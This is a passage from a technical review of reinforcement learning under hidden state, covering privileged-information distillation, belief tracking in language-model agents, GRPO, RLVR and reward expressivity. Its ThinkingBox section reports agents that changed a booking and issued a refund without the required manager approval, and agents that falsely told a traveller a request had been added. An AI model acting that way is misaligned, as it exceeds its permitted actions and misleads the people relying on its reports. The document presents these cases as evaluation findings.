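The tiger problem also shows how copying can fail. A teacher that sees the tiger opens the other door at once and never listens. To a pupil that can't see the tiger, the teacher appears to open each door at random half the time. The pupil copies it best by opening a door at random, which loses 45 on average, although listening first would lead to a gain. More examples would not help the pupil, and Cai and colleagues proved that copying can stay below the best achievable policy even with unlimited data and informative observations.

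Copying works if the pupil can figure out what the teacher saw. Cai and colleagues proved that copying is efficient if the previous state, the last action and the new observation always determine the new state. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) gives the example of a driving program whose teacher saw the exact positions of everything on the road. The pupil had only a camera, but the picture contained the same information.

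### Copying a teacher or learning from reward

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, compared the two approaches on simulated walking robots, including a humanoid and a dog. The teacher saw the robot's full state, while the pupil usually saw only the three latest images. When the robots moved exactly as commanded, distillation gave the best results on all three tasks and took less time than reinforcement learning without the hidden state. These results required the teacher to also correct the pupil in situations the pupil's own actions had led to. Only imitating recordings of the teacher gave worse results on the harder tasks.

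Song and colleagues then added random errors to the robots' movements. As the errors grew, reinforcement learning improved relative to distillation and eventually overtook it. Reinforcement learning also sometimes improved when the agent saw more images, while the pupil copying the teacher did not. Their explanation is that when movements are predictable, each image narrows down the state and nothing makes it uncertain again. Random errors bring back uncertainty at every step, so the pupil never knows exactly which situation the teacher is responding to.

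In the experiments, teachers trained with larger random errors also produced better pupils, and the improvement was substantial for the humanoid. The best teacher was therefore not always the one trained for the conditions at hand. A teacher trained with larger errors tends to act similarly in similar states, so it matters less if the pupil confuses them. The experiments covered only three simulated robots, but the results agree with the theory.

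Developers of language models now use a similar method. One copy of a model, the teacher, is given a worked solution, while another copy, the student, is given only the problem. The student writes an answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each word. According to Robert and Qader's review, this method matched or exceeded GRPO in mathematics while generating far less text. But in other experiments, models that normally reason at length became up to 17% worse. Because the teacher has the solution, it is less likely to produce words such as "wait" and "maybe". The student therefore learns to leave them out, although they mark the points where it would have reconsidered.

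*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general reason for the remaining gap. Like the pupil in front of the two doors, a pupil that cannot see the teacher's extra information can at best match the teacher's average behaviour, however long it trains.

The teacher's information therefore affects how well the pupil learns. Robert and Qader cite an experiment in which pupils scored 63.0 on an exam benchmark when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when it had the final answer and 71.3 when it had hints about the steps. The teacher with hints was also a stronger model.

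A pupil's improvement does not prove that the extra information helped. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested three sizes of the Qwen3 model on mathematics and found that teachers shown only the problem often did as well as or better than teachers shown the solution. The gains depended on whether the teacher reasoned at length before answering.

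Copying a teacher may also make a pupil less likely to look for information. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), the teacher saw only the relevant part of a picture, while the pupil saw the whole picture and could use tools to examine it. The pupil learned what to answer but not when or where to look, and it used the tools less.

Adding a reward can help with this because it can favor behavior that differs from the teacher's. In one method from *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the pupil is trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the teacher. The teacher is given a stronger model's actions but not its reasoning, and the pupil still benefits from this information.

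### Decision trees that have to ask

Sometimes designers create partial observability themselves. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) wanted to train policies that people can read, such as decision trees for medicine. They tested a known method on a grid of four squares, one of which was the goal. The best simple tree has a single check, whether the agent is in the left half, and moves the agent right if it is and down if it is not.

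To make the agent build a tree, the method hides the agent's position and lets the agent ask questions about it. The agent chooses each action based on the answers it has received since its last move, then forgets them. If it could see its position, it would not need to ask.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found the best tree in 3% of runs when the agent could not see its position, and the best policy in 50% of runs when it could. Across the study, the algorithms most often settled on a tree with no questions, which always makes the same move. Versions that used the hidden position during training did better but still failed most of the time.

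Kohler and colleagues then tried a classification task in which the agent's choices had no effect on which example came next. This removed the partial observability, and reinforcement learning consistently found the best tree. The comparison is strong evidence that hidden state caused the failures, at least for agents without long-term memory. An agent with long-term memory might do better, but its policy would no longer be a simple tree.

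### What this means for contract review

Contract review meets some of these conditions. The client's priorities are hidden, but the agent can ask about them, and the answers are usually much better than a coin flip. Designers can improve this sensor, for example by letting the agent ask more questions or showing it how the client settled earlier disputes. Unlike opening a combination lock, the task also allows partial success, because a contract with one bad clause may still be useful.

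The supplier's intentions are harder to learn. A supplier that plans to use the price clause may send the same draft and give the same assurances as one that does not. At the time of the review, α is close to zero for these intentions. The difference may show only years later, after many more decisions.

Privileged information could help with both. Developers could write simulated clients and suppliers whose priorities and plans they know, and give that information to a critic. Training the agent to copy a teacher that has the same information would be risky, because the teacher would never need to ask the client anything, so the agent might not learn to ask.

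The number of hidden states is another obstacle. Even 20 yes-or-no facts about the parties can combine in about a million ways. If the number of episodes grows with S^1.5, it would be on the order of a billion, about the same as the number of sequences in the lock. The facts in real contracts are often related or irrelevant to each other, so an agent may need far fewer episodes, but the guarantees do not show this.

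The guarantees also assume a finite number of states, and Liu and colleagues' algorithm must be given that number. Nobody can list everything that might matter to a five-year supply contract. Halpern and colleagues found that undiscovered states do little harm, but their agent could see a new state on reaching it. In contract review, an unforeseen problem may stay hidden until long after the agent has finished. Simulated clients would not expose such problems, because their designers can include only problems they have thought of.

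## Hidden facts in the work of language-model agents

Language-model agents start with far more knowledge than the learners in these proofs, but much of what matters in their work is still hidden from them. An agent that handles hotel bookings has to query the booking system to see what a reservation contains and ask the traveller about anything the first message left out. Researchers therefore often describe such work as a POMDP.

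### An office task as a POMDP

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, do this for ThinkingBox, Microsoft's environment for testing and training agents on service tasks such as hotel bookings, car insurance claims and IT support. The agent talks with a simulated user and uses software tools to read and change a company's records. The same description fits contract review.

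| Part of the POMDP | ThinkingBox | Contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | The company's records, and what the user knows and wants | The client's priorities, the supplier's plans, and files the agent has not opened |
| Observations | The request, the company's policy, the user's replies and the tools' output | The draft, the emails the agent opens and the client's answers |
| Actions | Sending a message, using a tool or ending the task | Flagging or redrafting a clause, asking a question or approving the text |
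| Reward | 1 if the result passes every check, otherwise 0 | A proxy, such as a senior lawyer's opinion |

The history is the conversation so far, including the tools' output. Some of the hidden state is material that the agent has not opened yet. For example, each task in APEX-Agents, a test by Mercor (2026), takes place in a simulated company with dozens of documents and its own chat and email servers.

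Reading a file or asking a question gives the agent information about hidden facts, as listening does in the tiger problem. The description also covers identical requests that need different responses, for example because one booking requires a manager's approval and another does not.

Real work differs from this description. Li and colleagues' simulated user is cooperative and has a fixed goal, and only the agent can directly change the records. A real client may change their mind, and coworkers may edit the same file. In ThinkingBox, the code and the simulated user's instructions determine the probabilities in T and O, but nobody can write these down for a real client. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Belief Memory* that even the list of possible states may grow as the agent works.

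A POMDP also defines what an agent could infer from its history, which may be much more than a language model actually infers.

### Belief inertia

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that overlook what they have just observed. Its main example is ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in which the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands. An agent may read that there is a knife on the table and then reason that it still has to find a knife. This kind of neglect was the most common failure in unsuccessful attempts.

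To measure what an agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether the key is in the box, and compared how strongly the language model favoured each answer. They then subtracted any preference it showed when asked the same question without a history. They applied this test to 100 cases of neglect, from agents trained by imitation and agents trained by reinforcement learning. The average belief changed in three stages:

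1. Before the action, the agent had no strong belief about the fact in question.
2. After the action, but before seeing the result, it strongly believed something false.
3. After seeing the result, its belief moved slightly towards the truth but remained wrong.

Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. Under Bayes' rule, one reliable observation can overturn a strong belief, and a plain statement that there is a knife on the table is about as reliable as an observation can be. The agents seem to have given too much weight to what they expected to see.

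In a second experiment, the researchers added a description of the true state to the history in the same 100 cases. The beliefs became correct, and both kinds of agent succeeded much more often. This is nearly a comparison of the same task with a partial and a full view, but the agents had already received the crucial fact as an observation, so the improvement mainly shows how badly they had used it. The experiment does not show how much hidden state reduces success in ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose cases in which the agents had ignored something.

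In their remedy, the agent writes down what it expects from an action, compares this with the observation, and rewrites a short description of the situation. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GRPO. Its success rate rose from 70.8% to 79.1% on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks and from 52.8% to 70.8% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. The gains were only 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that they did not train and that already reasoned before each action. The comparison does not show whether the size of the model or the lack of training explains the difference.

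### Uncertain memory

Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next, and a wrong belief can last much longer there. Liao and colleagues describe how this happens with an agent that uses an online service:

1. The service fails to respond several times. It may be permanently out of order, or it may only be limiting the number of requests for a while.
2. The agent stores a single conclusion, "API X failed". (An API is an interface through which programs use a service.)
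3. In later sessions, it reads this note and avoids the service.
4. Because it no longer tries the service, it never sees any evidence that the note is wrong.

An agent that reviews contracts could make the same mistake with a client who once wrote "price is no problem" about a small order. If it records that the client does not care about prices, it may stop asking about price clauses.

Liao and colleagues' program, BeliefMem, stores several explanations for the same observations, each with its own probability. When a new observation supports an explanation, the program raises the probability p to

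p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

where Δ is the strength of the evidence, between 0 and 1. For example, an explanation with a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.8 if the new evidence has a strength of 0.5. The program never goes above 0.99, so no explanation becomes certain. If an observation supports a competing explanation instead, the old one falls to 0.25. When the agent consults its memory, it sees all the stored explanations with their probabilities, which gives it a reason to try the service again.

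These numbers are not a true belief state. They do not have to add up to 1, and a Bayesian update would lower an explanation's number by an amount that depends on the evidence, rather than always to 0.25. But an exact update would require a complete list of explanations, which the agent does not have.

The researchers tested the program on ALFWorld and on LoCoMo, a benchmark with questions about long conversations spread over up to 35 sessions. It had better average performance on both than the other memory methods they tested. The LoCoMo test used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, and newer models may benefit less.

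### Limited context

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in long tasks the software around it often drops the oldest part of the history or replaces it with a summary. The agent may then lose a fact it observed earlier, and with it the ability to tell two situations apart.

*Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes this limit in its POMDP. The agent sees only part of its history, and the facts hidden from it include its progress on the task. In a test on WebShop, a simulated online shop, having the agent estimate its progress before every action lowered the success rate from 57.4% to 53.5% with a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% with GPT-5.1. In one case, the agent thought it had already selected a colour that was only available, and estimated that the task was 80% complete. A wrong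 estimate can do harm because the agent bases its next action on it.

Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3% when the researchers first showed the model earlier attempts with progress estimates written after the outcome was known. With random estimates on the same attempts, it was 57.8% and 45.3%, so the estimates themselves seem to have helped. With the better estimates, the agent in the colour example judged the task to be 45% complete from the same history.

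Ma and colleagues then trained smaller Qwen models to review their own finished attempts and rewarded them partly for progress according to these reviews. This raised success on WebShop by 6 to 12 percentage points compared with ordinary training, depending on model size.

A summary can also replace most of the history. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into subtasks. Within a subtask, the agent sees only its latest observation and a short summary, which it rewrites after every step. With this method, the language model Mistral-7B succeeded in 97.0% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 74.8% for GLIDER, an earlier method that also divides tasks but keeps the history.

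The agent therefore did not need the full history, as long as the summary contained the right facts. It learned which facts to keep by training on examples that a DeepSeek model had written, based on expert solutions. For a supply contract, it may be much harder to know in advance what to keep. A remark in an early email may seem irrelevant until the agent reaches a related clause on page 30.

### An external belief module

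Another approach moves the belief update out of the language model. In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue that a language model responds to the wording of its history, even when different wordings imply the same belief. In the tiger problem, for example, one growl from the left justifies the same belief as growls from the left, the right and the left again. A language model may still respond differently to the two histories because their texts differ.

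Their program calculates the belief with Bayes' rule and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities. The model then chooses whether to listen or open a door. They compared this arrangement with two conventional planning algorithms and four other ways of using a language model, including one in which the model described its uncertainty in words. They report that calculating the belief outside the model improved the returns, the accuracy of the agent's probabilities and the consistency of its decisions.

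But the calculation has to be right. An earlier version of the algorithm accidentally left out the prediction step, in which the agent works out how its action may have changed the state. Without this step, the agent in the tiger problem would carry its old belief into the next round, even though the tiger may now be behind the other door.

The program also needs a full model, as any exact belief update does. That model is easy to specify for two doors and growls of known accuracy. For a contract, someone would have to estimate, say, how likely a supplier with bad intentions is to give friendly answers. Chattopadhayay and Halder's guarantee also fails if the language model sees the raw history, so it wouldn't cover an agent that reviews contracts, which has to read the documents.

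### Asking before acting

All of these methods help an agent use what it has already observed. An agent that is missing a fact also has to recognise this and find it out. In ThinkingBox, Li and colleagues test this directly by dividing what the user knows into an opening request and further facts that the simulated user reveals only when the agent asks. In some tasks the agent also has to confirm an irreversible change or refuse the request.

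An agent can fail by acting too soon. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval for this change, but in 15 of 20 attempts the language model Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval, refunded money, closed the support ticket and told the traveller that everything was done. In another example, an agent told a traveller that it had added a request for a quiet room, but the field in the booking was still empty.

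As in the tiger problem, a reward for the final result can teach an agent to seek information, even if no one rewards the question itself. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p if it guesses what the user wants and with probability q if it asks first. Asking then raises the average reward by q − p. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time when it guesses and 95% of the time when it asks, the difference is 0.25. But the agent has to ask in some of its training attempts, or the algorithm can't compare asking with guessing. This is easier for a language model than for an agent that starts with random actions, because the language model has already learned from people's conversations that it can ask questions.

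ThinkingBox does not penalise questions, although it limits the length of each attempt. Training could therefore favour questions that hardly improve the result. A real client would lose patience, so a reward for contract review should include a penalty for each question, like the loss of 1 for listening in the tiger problem. If the penalty is c, asking is worthwhile only if q − p is greater than c. The designers would still have to choose c to suit the client.

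### Training on the final records

ThinkingBox can also help answer the more general question of whether hidden state prevents learning when the result is easy to check. In October 2026, Microsoft published a training experiment on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a detailed report from the Korean PyTorch community, describes how the experiment worked.

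The reward depends on what the agent leaves in the database. For the quiet-room request, Microsoft's check tests whether the booking contains the request and whether the agent has closed the support ticket correctly. The agent may use any sequence of steps that leads to the right records. It receives 1 if every check succeeds and 0 otherwise, with no reward along the way. Thirty of the test's 507 tasks also check what the agent tells the user. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, technical breakdowns do not count as failures by the agent, which removes one source of error from the score.

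The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B with 50 steps of GRPO on 187 tasks. They had chosen tasks that the model sometimes passed and sometimes failed before training. They then tested it 20 times on each of the 507 tasks it had not trained on.

| Result on 507 tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
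| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

In the hotel example, the trained model did not change the booking or the payments in any of the 20 attempts, and all the records were correct in 19 of them.

The number of tasks passed every time rose much more steeply than the average. This is possible because a task that the agent passes 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of 20 successes in a row, whereas at 99% the chance is 82%. Microsoft's researchers think training shifted the model towards approaches that worked repeatedly, and perhaps away from some that worked only occasionally. The drop from 453 to 446 tasks could also be due to chance.

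So hidden state alone did not prevent learning. The agent still had to query the records to see them and ask the user for further facts, and a failed attempt did not show which step had gone wrong. The combination lock has the same kind of final reward, but its observations reveal nothing and success is extremely rare. In ThinkingBox, the agent can usually get what it needs by querying the tools or asking the user, and the untrained model already passed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts.

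The experiment does not show how much faster the model would have learned with the records and the user's facts in full view, which would require another training run on the same tasks. The higher success rate also does not show whether the model learned to ask better questions or mainly to follow company policy more carefully, as in the hotel example.

It is also unclear how far the improvement extends to other kinds of work. As PyTorchKR notes, Microsoft's post describes the test tasks as coming from different fields than the training tasks, but the project's documentation describes them as new tasks from the same fields. The training tasks are not public, so outsiders cannot easily check which description is right.

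Stronger language models also find these tasks difficult. PyTorchKR lists the following results, all measured by Microsoft's researchers.

| Language model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.16% | 241 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 82 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 60.78% | 107 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 51.70% | 38 |

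The trained Qwen model has a higher average than GPT-6 Astra, but it passes fewer than half as many tasks on every attempt. That consistency may matter more than the average to a company that lets an agent change its records. Even Claude Opus 5.5 fails about a third of its attempts, although the simulated user answers its questions and never switches to a different goal.

Contract review also lacks this kind of reward. A program can check whether a booking contains the right room, but it cannot look up in a database whether a redrafted price clause will protect the manufacturer in the fourth year.

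## What a clear reward does inside the learning algorithm

Microsoft's researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B to do office work better, using only a score of 0 or 1 at the end of each attempt. They trained it on these scores with GRPO, which is a policy-gradient method, like most reinforcement learning algorithms used on language models.

### From scores to a better policy

A basic policy-gradient update has four steps:

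1. The agent makes several attempts with its current policy, which chooses actions partly at random.
2. The verifier scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, usually an estimate of the average score, from each score. The difference is the advantage, which is positive if the attempt went better than expected.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters slightly. Every action in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every action in an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less likely. A larger advantage leads to a larger adjustment.

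In symbols, the direction of the adjustment is the average over attempts of

A × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where A is the advantage, aₜ the action at step t and hₜ the history up to then. The expression ∇ log π stands for the change in parameters that would most increase the probability of that action.

The transition and observation probabilities T and O do not appear in this formula, so the agent can learn without access to the hidden state or a model of the environment, as long as it can make attempts. The algorithm also works without information about how the verifier arrived at a score, but the score is its only information about the goal.

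Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The algorithm makes G attempts at the same task and uses their average score as the baseline. If the scores are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

GRPO then adjusts the parameters to increase

J = average of min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β × (distance from a reference model)

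The average covers every word in every attempt (more exactly, every token, which can be part of a word). The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of word t under the adjusted policy, divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The clip function limits this ratio to a narrow range. If ε is 0.2, for example, making a word from a good attempt more than 20% more likely in one round doesn't increase the objective any further. The last term penalizes the policy for moving far from a reference model, usually the one it started from. Some developers set β to zero, which removes this term.

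Suppose the agent attempts a hotel task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. GRPO reinforces each success more strongly when successes are rarer.

| Successes in eight attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
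|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The update depends only on differences within the group, so a grader who takes ten points off every attempt causes the same update as one who doesn't. However, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If seven attempts score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had succeeded and the other seven had failed, even if the grader gave the extra 0.01 arbitrarily.

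### Why the agent has to succeed sometimes

If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. This is why Microsoft's researchers chose training tasks that their model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. An agent that succeeds 25% of the time fails all eight attempts in 10% of groups, and one that succeeds 1% of the time does so in 92% of groups. In a task like the combination lock, all eight attempts fail in almost every group.

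Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied how to get past this point. They used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build factories that sort robots, and invented a programming language for the solutions. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none in 128 attempts each, and GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress.

The model then received partial credit for each test that its program passed. It improved for about 100 steps and stalled, with almost no complete solutions. When the researchers switched back to the pass-or-fail reward at that point, the model succeeded in less than 1% of attempts for about 450 steps, then quickly learned to solve the whole family. Partial credit was a poor substitute for the real goal, but it brought the model close enough to succeed by chance.

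Other policy-gradient methods can also learn from groups in which every attempt fails. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, scored failures as −1 and did not subtract the group's average, so each failed answer became less likely. Making failed answers less likely only helps if a good answer is among the alternatives that become more likely.

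### New abilities or sharper old ones

Because GRPO can only reinforce what a model has already produced, researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches new abilities or just makes existing ones more reliable. They usually compare the trained model with the base model, the version before reinforcement learning. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

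Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The researchers also checked that the base model was not just guessing. Of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved in one set, 24 had at least one sound solution. They concluded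 that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve.

Several experiments support this view. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a Qwen3-14B model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve and gained only 5.4%.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a small model knew by teaching it to solve arithmetic puzzles forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. They then trained it with GRPO on longer puzzles. The model that knew both strategies learned which one suited each puzzle and reached at least 95%, while models that knew only one levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The researchers saw no new strategy emerge.

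However, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) did find new strategies in puzzles where the model shortens a string of letters by applying rules. One rule replaces "ae" with "c", and another replaces "bc" with "a". The researchers made the hard puzzles too long to solve one rule at a time within the space allowed. After training with a pass-or-fail reward, the model had learned to combine rules, for instance by turning "bae" directly into "a". Within 16 attempts, it could reliably solve puzzles that the base model had never solved in 1,024. A program checked every step, so the researchers know these shortcuts were valid.

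Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that a model able to perform two operations on text could learn through reinforcement learning to apply one after the other. It could then handle longer combinations than those it had trained on. Training the model to predict the next word on the same data did not have this effect.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. If a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time, the model solves the problem about once in 10 million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, it solves the problem 35% of the time. The base model could always have produced the solution, but too rarely for anyone to get it in practice.

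Reinforcement learning can help a model solve new problems or only make it more reliable, depending on how hard the tasks are and what the model has already seen. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, first trained small models on problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations then raised pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, by up to 42 percentage points. Training on problems the model had already mastered raised only pass@1, and training on problems that were far too hard did not help. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when the model had not yet seen worked solutions to the same questions, but only made the model more reliable when it had.

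Chen, Zheng and colleagues add that a fall in pass@256 can hide gains. In their experiment, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They traced the losses to continued training on problems the model could already solve. From the fifth to the twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A version of the training that mostly skipped problems already solved kept most of the gain in pass@1 without lowering pass@256 on any of four benchmarks.

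These results suggest that a clear reward can teach a model to combine its skills in new ways, but the model needs those skills first, and even then it may fail. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually could not combine them, and they scored near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Most of these experiments used small models and short training runs, so they may understate what leading developers can achieve.

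### Credit for individual steps

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and less if the result is predictable. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, each score carries about 0.08 bits on average. An attempt may include thousands of words and dozens of tool calls, and GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. When a hotel agent succeeds despite a pointless search, the update makes the search more likely too. The problem of working out which actions contributed to a result is called credit assignment.

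GRPO addresses it only through comparison. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that it reinforces a feature of the attempts in proportion to

(share of successes with the feature) − (share of failures with the feature)

In the group with two successes and six failures, suppose the agent checked the company's policy in both successes and in one failure. The share of successes with a check minus the share of failures with one is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83, so the update makes checking more likely. If the agent ran a pointless search in one success and three failures, the difference is 1/2 − 3/6 = 0, so on balance the update doesn't change the probability of that search.

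In a group this small, chance can easily mislead the algorithm. If the agent makes the pointless search in half of its attempts, both successes will include it one time in four. These errors average out over many groups, but longer tasks need more groups. If 100 independent decisions contribute equally to a score, each explains only 1% of the variation in it. Detecting the effect of one decision then takes roughly 100 times as many attempts as it would if that decision alone determined the score.

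Comparing successes with failures still helps. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model only to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster than with GRPO at first but then stalled, because it also copied the invalid steps in those attempts. GRPO suppressed many of these steps because they were more common in failures.

Hidden state makes credit harder to assign, because a bad decision can turn out well. In the tiger problem, for example, opening a door after one growl is a mistake, but it looks like a good choice on most attempts.

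Developers can assign credit in more detail by using a critic like AlphaStar's. If the critic's estimate of the chance of success rises from 50% to 70% after a question to the client, the question gets a credit of 0.2. But the critic has to learn these estimates from the same final scores, and it may be as large as the policy. Shao and colleagues left the critic out of GRPO to save memory and computation.

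Another option is to reward individual steps. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy in their experiments, where a program could check each step. In contract review, a person would have to judge whether a question or a redrafted clause had helped, and it might be years before anyone could know whether that judgment was right.

### Whether rewards can express every goal

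So far, the goal has been a number that a program can calculate. The reward hypothesis is the much broader claim that any goal can be expressed through rewards.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed the related hypothesis that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that seeks to avoid hunger must recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and plan for the winter. The paper does not prove that an agent would learn such abilities in a reasonable time, and it does not explain how to write a suitable reward for a given goal.

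*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some goals cannot be written as a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose an agent fills in two clauses of a contract and can call the other company "Supplier" or "Seller" in each. Either word is fine, but the agent should use the same one in both.

If the agent sees only the current clause, a Markov reward has to give each word in each clause a fixed number of points. The two consistent contracts, Supplier–Supplier and Seller–Seller, together use each word once in each clause, and so do the two inconsistent ones. Both pairs therefore have the same total score, so the consistent contracts cannot both score higher than the inconsistent ones.

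The problem disappears if the state includes the first clause, because the reward can then depend on whether the second clause matches it. A language model's history includes what it has already written, and its developers usually score the whole text, so this limit matters little when training language models. However, scoring the whole text makes it harder to tell which parts raised or lowered the score.

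Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out when the reward hypothesis holds in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023). They treated a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and proved that a Markov reward can represent it if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
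- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third option does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- A condition on time: putting the same first step before two futures may change how much the difference between them matters, but never which one is better.

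The contract example breaks the last condition if the agent sees only one clause at a time, because the agent should prefer whichever term, "Supplier" or "Seller", it used in an earlier clause it can't see.

Professional judgement can violate other axioms. A lawyer may be unable to compare a draft that secures delivery with one that secures compensation. A rule never to reveal a client's secrets, whatever the possible benefit, violates continuity. Three lawyers can each have consistent preferences but be inconsistent as a group. If they rank three drafts A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no set of scores can match the group's preferences.

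Developers can still choose a number, for example by averaging the lawyers' marks or setting a very large penalty for revealing secrets. But the reward then reflects the developers' compromise rather than the original preferences.

### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

Even a suitable reward may be hidden from the learner. In a monitored MDP, a separate process, the monitor, determines when the agent sees its reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes this problem from rare rewards, where the agent still sees a zero when it earns nothing. To see a hidden reward, the agent may first have to do something that lowers its total reward, such as press a button that turns on monitoring and incurs a penalty.

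*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* proposes an algorithm for settings where some rewards may never be visible. The algorithm assumes the lowest possible value for rewards that the agent has never seen, but sets aside some episodes to look for them. For rewards that the agent has seen only a few times, it uses optimistic estimates, which encourage the agent to learn more about them.

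The researchers tested this in a small maze with a treasure worth 1, a snake with a penalty of 10, and squares with a hidden penalty of 10. Their agent learned to avoid those squares and reach the treasure, even when monitoring carried a penalty and revealed the reward only 5% of the time. An agent using an earlier method kept visiting the squares. The new algorithm did better in 43 of 48 test environments and about equally well in the other five.

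Learning slows as rewards become harder to see. The paper proves a limit on how many steps the agent can spend acting poorly that grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. A reward that is visible 5% of the time could require up to 20 times as many steps as one that is always visible. In the maze, an agent that knew in advance how the monitor worked needed 30% fewer steps.

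An agent can also predict hidden rewards from visible ones, as the plant-watering robot did. In another test by Mohammedalamen and Bowling, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of a room, but it learned to water plants equally well in both halves. No algorithm could guarantee this result, because the rewards on the right might have been different from those on the left. The robot's guess happened to be correct.

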